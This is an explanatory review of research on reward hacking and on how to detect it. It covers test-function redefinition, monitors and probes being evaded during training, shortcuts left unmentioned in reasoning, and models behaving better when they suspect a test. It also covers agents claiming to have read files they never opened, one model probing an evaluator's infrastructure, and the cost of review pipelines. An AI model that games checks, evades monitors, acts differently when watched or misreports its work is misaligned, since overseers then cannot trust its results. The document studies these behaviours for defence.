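The benchmark *Steering RL Training* compared penalising flagged answers with dropping them from training. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose scoring program called a function named run_tests(). A loophole let the model's own code redefine that function so that any answer passed. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole, yet the model found it in every run within about 100 training steps. Without any intervention, the trained models gamed 79% of the evaluation problems, compared with almost none for models trained without the loophole.

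The researchers also ran the full set of tests separately, so they knew which answers were gamed and could simulate a perfect check, as well as checks that made random errors. With the perfect check, penalising gamed answers cut gaming to about 0% and dropping them cut it to 0.9%. Both left the model better at programming than one trained with the loophole closed. The researchers were surprised that dropping every gamed answer left any gaming. They attribute it to answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. The check passed these, so the model kept replacing the function.

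When the simulated check was 90% accurate, the model learned to game its reward in one of three runs with penalties, and the average gaming rate was 15%. At the same accuracy, dropping flagged answers prevented less gaming than penalizing them but did less damage to the model's programming ability. Wrong penalties probably teach the model to avoid correct code.

The researchers also used examples of this hack to train a probe of the model's internal activity. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it prevented gaming in all three runs. When they dropped the flagged answers instead, gaming occurred in one of the three runs.

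Wong, Engels and Nanda got much worse results with the same model and loophole in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They trained for twice as many steps, did ten runs per setting and used checks that were not tailored to this hack. One was an AI judge, Qwen3 235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking, and the other was a probe trained on different data. They set both to a false-alarm rate of about 5% and penalised flagged answers. In most runs, the model still learned to exploit the loophole. The models trained against the judge ended up solving slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

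The most likely reason the probe failed here but worked in the earlier benchmark is its training data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from runs that had exploited this loophole, it suppressed gaming too. But developers can train such a probe only for a hack they have already found.

### When gaming pays

The rewards in the November experiment make it possible to calculate how good a check has to be. A program that passed earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of problems that an honest attempt solves. On average, a gamed answer earns 3.5 − 3d points and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. Honest work therefore pays better when

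d − f > 1 − s

Suppose the model solves 35% of problems and the check is right 90% of the time on both gamed and honest answers. The check then flags 90% of gamed answers and 10% of honest ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. Because that gap is larger than the 65% of problems the model fails to solve, honest attempts score higher, averaging 1.25 points against 0.8 for gamed ones. If the check is right only 70% of the time, the gap falls to 40 percentage points and gaming scores higher.

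Easier problems raise s, which makes gaming relatively less attractive. This fits the study's finding that, without any check, every run on the standard, hard problems learned to game, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

The formula treats d as fixed, but it wasn't fixed for the real checks. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Gamed answers increasingly came with reassuring additions. Explanations followed the code in 29% of them and printed test cases with labels appeared in 21%, compared with 5% for each in runs without a judge. Each trait correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the fall.

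Simulated checks with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Accuracy before training also didn't predict which judges would stay reliable during it. Four judges scored about the same beforehand, but a model trained against the most capable, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for one trained against Qwen3 235B.

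The models first learned to write gamed answers of a kind the probe had misread from the start. Later, they also changed their internal activity so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. The second change is more worrying because it could also defeat other tools that read a model's internals, without any visible sign in the answers. Dropping flagged answers completely prevented the second change, though models still gamed by writing answers the probe misread. When the judge did the flagging, dropping answers worked no better than penalising them.

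Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the gaming. Larger penalties stopped it more often, but in the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers, because wrong answers helped it lower the probe's score.

Wong and colleagues then tried an improved design on two other tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging, added easier problems, used a stronger judge, and dropped answers flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. In the medical task, patients suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time, and the model can earn partial reward by agreeing. In the biography task, it can raise its score by inventing details. The table shows the change in the gaming rate compared with no check.

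| Task | Check | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, the improved design reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the invented details that emerged in the new training, compared with 68% of the bad examples in its own training data.

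These results are encouraging for a redesigned judge, but the researchers could measure them only because they knew the loophole. They also used only one small model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers. A larger model might evade a check in more sophisticated ways.

### Losing the written reasoning

A penalty can also destroy evidence that reviewers rely on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

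This was an accident in one run, but it agrees with earlier research. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising a model for what a judge sees in its reasoning can make that reasoning obscure without stopping the gaming. They also cite later work by Drori and colleagues suggesting that penalties on the final output alone may have a similar effect. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is therefore a sensible precaution, though it may not be enough.

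Reviewers may lose this evidence even if nobody penalises it, because newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described this trend in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty.

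Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave topics out in real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

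How much this matters depends on what a reviewer uses the reasoning for. Judges of METR's MALT transcripts detected reward hacking about as well without the reasoning as with it, but a deliberate error like the dropped leap-year exception may be visible only there.

Step-by-step checking is affected more directly, because a reviewer can check only the steps on the page. If the model solves the problem without writing out its steps, the reviewer gets a bare answer or an explanation written afterwards. A later explanation may be acceptable for a mathematical proof, since a complete proof is valid however the model found it. For most other work, the explanation may omit whatever led to the answer.

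Reviewers also shouldn't take innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that a model was honest. In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

### Recognising a test

A model can behave differently when it suspects a test, even without training on that particular check. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* lists some clues models pick up on, such as the word "testbed", a tool for submitting answers, or a user who writes too formally.

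In November 2026, peralice measured how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. The test used a honeypot, a task with an obvious shortcut planted in it. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell from 57% to 53%.

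peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Because such runs are expensive, it covers a single change to a single environment, chosen because that change had been the most telling in previous tests. The honeypot is also unlike ordinary work. The post originally had a title calling the model "Very, Very Paranoid", which peralice withdrew after a reader's comment.

The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Kouremetis tried explicit warnings on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks. Under the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The added line, though neutral, had about as much effect on Fable 5.2 as this detailed ban had on those models on average. Four of the 22 models cheated more under a warning, and cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

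On either reading, the honeypot result depends heavily on what Fable 5.2 believes the task is for. The result doesn't measure how often the model recognises a test on its own. If the model had always recognised this one, the extra line should have made no difference.

In Anthropic's own audits, an AI judge assessed whether the model's internal activity in each transcript showed that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

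Even a small amount of this can make a published gaming rate misleading. Suppose a model games 34% of tasks when it suspects nothing and 7% when it suspects a test, and suppose it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% ≈ 10%

but in real use, if the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate is 34%.

Fable 5.2's low scores elsewhere are also less reassuring than they look. The model cheated in almost no runs in most environments of peralice's own benchmark, and peralice thought for a while that Anthropic might have solved simple reward hacking. A closer reading of the few flagged runs then showed that the model had described its own code falsely, as mentioned earlier.

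peralice then tried an ordinary programming task from Terminal Bench that happened to have exploitable flaws. Fable 5.2 cheated there too, by doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured and by tailoring its optimisations to the evaluation data. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the model mainly avoids the kind of cheating that is easiest to recognise as a trap, and a reviewer who skims its answers will miss much of the rest.

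The two problems could reinforce each other. If developers penalise shortcuts only in artificial tasks, a model may learn to recognise those tasks rather than to avoid shortcuts. Nobody has shown that this happened with Fable 5.2.

### Keeping checks reliable

Using different checks for training and final evaluation is an obvious precaution, and the November experiments support it. But they also show that a judge left out of training isn't necessarily independent of the one used in it. Training against Qwen3 235B cut that judge's accuracy by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same models' answers to three other judges, those judges' accuracy had also fallen, by 30% to 34%. The tricks that fooled one judge mostly fooled the others, perhaps because none of the judges was strong enough.

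A final check of a different kind offers better protection. In both sets of experiments, the researchers could tell how much gaming there was because they ran the complete tests where the model's code couldn't replace those tests. If they had relied only on a second language model, they would have missed much of the gaming.

To keep the final check separate, developers also have to limit how they use its results. If they look at the results after every training run and keep whichever model scores best, they select for models whose answers pass the check, even though the results never enter the reward.

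Fresh tests can help when models have trained against a check, and they can be harder for models to recognise, though there is little direct evidence for the second benefit. In *Steering RL Training*, the test function was always called run_tests() during training, but for the evaluation the researchers picked its name at random from a list of ten. The models still gamed 79% of problems, which showed that they had learned more than to redefine a function with that one name.

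Conclusions about test recognition also need frequent updating. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when it is obvious they are being tested.

There is better evidence that developers can make tests harder to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied this using Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to test another. Petri normally makes up the whole environment, but the researchers gave it real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build on. They showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. If the tests were perfectly realistic, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. The real materials raised its error rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, averaged over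 50 audits in which the model had to fix a bug but was not allowed to change a test that was impossible to pass.

This had no significant effect on how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gamed the task. The model may not have been adjusting its behaviour, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain. The experiment predates Fable 5.2, which would be a better subject because it reacts so strongly to one line.

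Realistic materials also do little to disguise a test when its scenario is implausible. In a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, using real prompts and tools left the test about as recognisable as before, with a rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Tests of ordinary programming work should be easier to disguise.

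Sampling real use avoids the need to disguise tests, since the work is genuine. Transluce's survey of real coding sessions showed that this can be done on a large scale. OpenAI also monitors its models during internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a short summary of other reporting. Models seem to mistake real use for a test only rarely. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent, the models mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time.

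Real work usually has no answer key, but some claims can still be checked by comparing an agent's final report with the record of what it did. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, used this method in a benchmark where 12 agents had to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. The agents that gave these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that had opened every file.

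The same comparison would work on real sessions, because a log of opened files exists whether or not the agent writes down its reasoning or suspects a test. But the log can't show that the agent understood the files it opened, so an agent trained against this check could learn to open every file without reading any of them carefully.

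## How the stages are combined and what they cost

A developer who uses hidden tests, an AI judge and human reviewers needs a rule for answers that one check flags and another doesn't. In the example below, the same two checks flag 45% of gamed answers under one rule for combining them and 95% under another.

### Two rules for combining checks

The developer can flag an answer if any check objects to it. Suppose two checks have detection rates d₁ and d₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent, a gamed answer escapes only when both checks miss it, so the combined rates are

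D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Adding a check under this rule raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. Acting only if every check objects lowers both:

D = d₁d₂

F = f₁f₂

Which rule is better depends on what happens after an answer is flagged. If a person will read the answer, a false alarm takes a few minutes to clear up, so it makes sense to flag whenever any check finds a problem. In EvilGenie, a person read every submission that at least one method had flagged. If a flag automatically fails a benchmark entry or stops an agent, a false alarm does direct harm, and it is safer to wait until the checks agree. Averaging several judges' scores, as CAISI's tool does, falls between the two rules.

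Independence is usually too generous an assumption, because checks tend to miss the same answers. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the independent case.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) provide data for estimating this correlation. They built AI judges to look for several kinds of flaws in benchmarks. The flaw closest to reward hacking is ground-truth access, where the model can get the answer without doing the task. In one case, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of the lines in the resulting plot. It read the labels in the plotting code without running the scripts.

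Two models judged 298 transcripts for this flaw. People graded the same transcripts without seeing the models' verdicts and found the flaw in 32.

| | Flawed transcripts flagged (of 32) | Other transcripts flagged (of 266) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 14 |
| Either judge | 20 | 28 |
| Either judge, if errors were independent | 24 | 31 |
| Both judges | 12 | 4 |
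| Both judges, if errors were independent | 8 | 1 |

Both judges missed the same 12 flawed transcripts, compared with about eight if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed on four false alarms instead of the one expected from independent errors, so their agreement was less reassuring than it should have been. For the other three kinds of flaws, the second judge caught nothing that the better one missed, though for one of those kinds the better judge missed none.

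The judges looked more independent on a later set of transcripts. Flagging a transcript when either judge objected caught 75% of ground-truth access, compared with the 83% expected if the judges were independent, and the results for the other flaws were close to what independence predicts. But this time the human graders could see the judges' verdicts. A flaw that both judges and the grader missed counted as no flaw, which makes the judges look more independent than they are.

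Hidden tests and an AI judge probably share fewer blind spots than two judges do, because the tests run the program and the judge reads it. A security alert can add a third type of check, since it requires neither testing the answer nor reading the transcript. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

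### A worked pipeline

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, of which 200 are gamed. Held-out tests catch 50% of the gamed answers and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. A judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, and its errors are independent of the tests' errors. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each answer they receive and wrongly clear 20% of the gamed ones.

| What reviewers read | Gamed answers | Honest answers | Review time | Gamed answers confirmed |
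|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the tests flag | 100 | 98 | 66 hours | 80 (40%) |
| Answers the judge flags | 180 | 490 | 223 hours | 144 (72%) |
| Answers either flags | 190 | 583 | 258 hours | 152 (76%) |
| Answers both flag | 90 | 5 | 32 hours | 72 (36%) |
| Every answer | 200 | 9,800 | 3,333 hours | 160 (80%) |

Reviewers who read only the answers flagged by the tests or the judge confirm nearly as many gamed answers as they would by reading everything, in about 8% of the time. Adding the tests to the judge takes 34 more hours of review and confirms only eight more gamed answers. That is over four hours for each additional answer, compared with about an hour and a half each for the judge alone. This comparison understates the value of the tests because they also reject ordinary wrong programs, which the example leaves out.

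Under the "either" rule, 48 gamed answers get through. Both checks missed ten of them, and reviewers wrongly cleared the other 38. Better reviewing would therefore help more than another automatic check. If reviewers wrongly cleared only a tenth of the gamed answers they read, they would confirm 19 more, whereas a perfect third check would add at most eight.

Assuming that reviewers miss only a fifth of gamed answers is also optimistic if they have no help. In the experiments described earlier, unaided people accepted 48% of the wrong programs from a model trained to pass easy tests, and 51% of incorrect assertions. At a 48% miss rate, the pipeline would confirm only 99 gamed answers, about half. Reviewers who see the evidence behind a flag may do better.

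Reviewers will also reject some honest answers. If they reject 5% of the honest answers they read, that would add 29 honest answers to the 152 gamed ones they reject, so about one in six rejected answers would be honest.

Blind spots shared by the tests and the judge have a limited effect in this example. At worst, the tests miss all 20 of the gamed answers that the judge misses, and the number flagged falls from 190 to 180. The loss would be larger if a new kind of gaming lowered the judge's 90% catch rate. If the judge caught only half of the gamed answers, the two checks together would flag 150 and reviewers would confirm 120.

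Any further step between the answer and the reviewer multiplies the losses. If the judge and tests cover only 90% of a model's use, and a later filter discards a tenth of the gamed answers they flag, the confirmed share falls to

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 62%

Developers' published figures often cover only part of this chain. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, looks at how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of simulated attacks, but not how many of these reach a person after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of use they monitor, the share of simulated attacks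 that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and how long this takes.

### Checking what nobody flagged

In the worked example, 9,227 answers reach users without anyone reading them. The developer doesn't know that only ten of these are gamed. To find out, reviewers can read a random sample. If they read n answers and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound p on the share of gamed answers solves

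(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly p = 3/n. For a clean sample of 300, the bound is about 1%, and 1% of 9,227 still allows about 92 missed answers. In that case, the automatic checks would have caught only two-thirds of the gamed answers instead of 95%. Reading the sample takes 100 hours.

With ten gamed answers among 9,227, a sample of 300 has a 72% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 2,400 answers, which would take 800 hours, three times as long as they spent on all the flagged answers.

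Finding a single gamed answer changes the estimate a lot, because each sampled answer represents about 31 unflagged ones. Finding one in a sample of 300 suggests about 31 missed gamed answers, with an upper bound of about 145.

The bound rises to about 3/(ns) if reviewers notice only a share s of the gamed answers they read. If they notice 80%, a clean sample of 300 allows about 115 missed answers instead of 92. Mohl and colleagues used this calculation to plan their study. To rule out a flaw in more than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts, they would need a clean sample of about 75 if the grader catches 80% of flaws, and about 120 if it catches half. They consider it practically impossible to rule out very low rates without an extremely large sample. A larger sample doesn't help with gaming that reviewers can't recognise at all.

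Random samples give an unbiased estimate of how common gamed answers are, but they are a slow way to find them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by evaluators from several institutions, suggests more promising places to look. These include answers that were nearly flagged, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. It also suggests running several detection methods in parallel and having a person review the cases where they disagree.

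Such disagreements can reveal serious errors by a judge model. In a benchmark of simulated conversations with a shop's customer service, Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 judge misclassified ordinary messages as leaked answers and gave one transcript the highest severity grade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader both gave it the lowest.

A targeted search can't show how many gamed answers remain, because reviewers deliberately read an unrepresentative selection. Developers who want to both find gamed answers and estimate how many remain can sample flagged and unflagged answers separately, read a larger share of the flagged ones, and weight each verdict by the number of answers it represents. Mohl and colleagues did this, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark.

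### What evaluators and developers recommend

CAISI, METR, AISI and the joint guide offer advice on arranging the stages or describe how organisations arrange their own. So do the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, and developers' system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. One example is Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

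| Source | Automatic stages | What people read | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | AI judges on transcripts, restored test files, hidden tests | Transcripts that the judges flag | Experience with its own logs |
| METR | Searches for odd scores and telltale words, AI judges | Flagged runs | Measured detection rates for the judges, practical experience for the rest |
| AISI | AI monitor on transcripts | Transcripts from every published capability evaluation | Monitor checked against known cases, human review as a matter of policy |
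| Dubois and colleagues | Several detection methods in parallel | Disagreements, borderline cases and a sample of unflagged transcripts | Mostly informal experience |
| International AI Safety Report | Layers of safeguards in general | Not specified | Survey of published evidence |
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | Automatic check of all transcripts | All runs with the maximum score | The company's own practice |

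The sources broadly agree that software should check everything and people should check a selection, but they differ on how to make that selection. CAISI uses AI judges to choose what people read, which is efficient but means nobody looks for what the judges miss. The joint guide, to which CAISI contributed, addresses this by telling evaluators to review unflagged cases as well.

AISI goes furthest, manually reviewing transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. This is hard to verify, because AISI would believe the same thing if its reviewers had missed a cheat. It treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds for the same reason.

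Anthropic selects runs for human review by how much it would matter if gaming were missed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that people validated every run with the maximum score. Gaming matters most in these runs because a top score may be mistaken for evidence of a new capability. According to the card, people also examined the model's behaviour through reports from pilot users, monitoring during training, automated audits and external testing.

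The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It does favour "defence-in-depth", meaning several layers of safeguards that can compensate for each other's failures. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the report also finds limited evidence of how well current measures work in real conditions. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram in the report that compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. The comparison suits gamed answers, because an extra layer helps only if it catches some that the other layers miss.

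The report's findings on human judgement are relevant to the last stage of a pipeline. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the report's concern about automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's results without enough scrutiny. As a precaution, the joint guide advises that people whose verdicts will be used to test a judge should not see the judge's output before giving their own.

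Evaluators also need a rule for handling confirmed cheating. CAISI suggests that people can find and discard the affected runs if cheating is rare, but that an AI judge should be part of the scoring and automatically mark those runs as failures if it is common. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why discarding works badly when cheating is common. When METR discarded the cheating runs instead of counting them as failures, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimated task length rose from 11.3 to 71 hours, and its confidence interval widened from 5–40 hours to 13–11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

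METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents. It credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR argues that a normal pre-release evaluation can't settle whether a model has learned this, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. It discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

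Developers express similar doubts about their own tests. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. Anthropic, writing about security incidents involving its own models, says it is challenging to reliably identify the most concerning behaviour before release.

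Researchers have measured the judges' detection rates, but the advice on how to arrange the stages rests mainly on experience. Dubois and colleagues write that much of what evaluators know comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for studies that compare strategies. They also don't know how large a sample an evaluator needs to validate a judge, though they used 25% of the dataset in their worked example.

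### What the checks cost

Costs vary enormously, from fractions of a cent to days of specialist time. The table collects figures from the studies discussed so far.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running hidden tests on one program | Usually seconds of computing |
| Strengthening a benchmark's tests with deliberately faulty programs | About $5 per task |
| One AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reading a coding transcript | $0.42 |
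| The same judge with partners from two other companies | $0.89 |
| AI analysts repeatedly searching very long transcripts from an OpenAI incident | About $300 per transcript |
| A programmer judging a one-line assertion | About 2 minutes |
| A contractor writing a critique of a short program | About 50 minutes |
| Experts marking every step of an olympiad-level solution | About 2.5 hours |
| Specialists refereeing a research-level proof | About a day and a half |
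| Engineers auditing one task in a coding benchmark | At least six people |

The first rows are cheap partly because the developer pays for the preparation once. If strengthening each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $5, the total would be $2,500, or about 23 cents for each of the 11,041 patches rechecked with the new tests. The cost per patch falls with every new patch. Human review doesn't get cheaper this way because someone has to read each new answer.

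If reviewers cost $50 an hour and the judge costs $0.42 per answer, running the worked pipeline on 10,000 answers costs $4,200 for the judge and about $12,900 for the reviewers. The total is about $17,000, or $1.70 per answer and about $112 per confirmed gamed answer. Having people read all 10,000 answers would cost about $167,000, or more than $1,000 per confirmed gamed answer. Specialists would cost much more than $50 an hour, and a long transcript would take much longer to review than the 20 minutes assumed here.

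Some runs are so long that paying a person to read them would be unaffordable. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. A person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Much of that may be repeated text, but reading even a tenth of it would take three months of full-time work.

Measuring how well a pipeline works can take more review time than running it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a judge's detection rate to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 confirmed bad cases. If 2% of answers are gamed, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 random answers to collect that many. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours, over six times the review time in the worked example. Reading more of the flagged answers reduces the work considerably, but Mohl and colleagues still struggled to reach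 100 cases. Their five reviewers gave 1,512 verdicts, counting each kind of flaw separately. In the ground-truth tests on new transcripts, 333 verdicts produced only 62 confirmed cases.

Labelled examples also go out of date. The joint guide advises evaluators to revalidate the whole set-up whenever they change the judging model. They can reuse the human labels for this, as CAISI does, but new models may game tasks in ways the old examples don't include.

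Review also delays results. The 258 hours of review in the worked example would take one person more than six weeks, or ten people a little over three days. AISI reports that cheating creates extra verification work and slows its results, but doesn't say by how many days. It expects this to get worse if developers release models faster, since outside evaluators will be under pressure to keep up. Adding reviewers shortens the delay only if they know the task well enough to judge the answers.

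### Matching review to the stakes

Whether an answer is worth reviewing depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an answer is gamed, s the chance that a reviewer notices, L the loss from accepting a gamed answer, and c the cost of the review. Ignoring the harm from wrongly rejected answers, a review pays for itself if

p × s × L > c

A 20-minute review at $50 an hour costs about $17. In the worked example, about a quarter of flagged answers are gamed, and reviewers notice 80% of those. Reviewing a flagged answer is therefore worthwhile if a gamed one would do more than about $85 of damage. About one in 920 unflagged answers is gamed, so reviewing all the unflagged answers is worthwhile only if each gamed one would do more than about $19,000 of damage.

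That second threshold assumes the developer knows how rare the missed answers are. After finding none in a random sample of 300, the developer can only say their share is probably below 1%. If it were 1%, the threshold would drop to about $2,100. A developer with answers of intermediate importance may therefore save money by paying for a larger random sample first.

For a throwaway script, running the tests may be enough. For code that many people will use, it makes sense to add an AI judge and have people read any answer that the tests or the judge flag. If a wrong answer could injure someone or compromise a critical system, an expert should probably read every answer, even those that passed. Such harm is hard to measure in money, and the probabilities are also least certain in these cases. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in cyber operations and military decisions,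 where unintended actions may be very harmful, and in AI safety research, where success is hard to verify.

One objection is that reviewing everything cancels the savings from using AI in the first place. Suppose a task takes a person W minutes, reviewing the AI's answer takes r minutes, and the person has to redo a share q of the answers after rejecting them. Leaving aside the cost of the AI itself, the time saved per answer is

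(1 − q)W − r

If a task takes an hour, review takes 20 minutes and a tenth of the answers need redoing, the AI saves an average of 34 minutes per task. If the task takes 20 minutes and the other figures stay the same, using the AI with full review takes an average of two minutes longer than doing the task without it. The objection therefore holds for tasks that take nearly as long to check as to do.

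Staged review avoids much of this reviewing time. In the worked pipeline, reviewers read fewer than 8% of the answers, so review time averages about a minute and a half across all answers. Using the AI for the 20-minute task then saves about 16 minutes per answer, even if people have to redo a tenth of the answers. Full review would not be much safer, letting through 40 gamed answers compared with 48 for staged review. It is worthwhile mainly when the reviewers are much better than the ones in this example.

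The objection is stronger where the automatic stages are weak. If a task has no tests, no known solution, and judges do badly on that kind of work, a person has to do most of the checking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that people can sometimes recognise reward hacking easily, when the model describes its strategy openly, but at other times need to know the task and read the code carefully. METR expects it might lose confidence in its manual review of flagged runs in the future. A reviewer who needs to understand a problem almost as well as someone who solved it will take almost as long. The AI then saves little time unless it also produces something easier to check, such as a formal proof.
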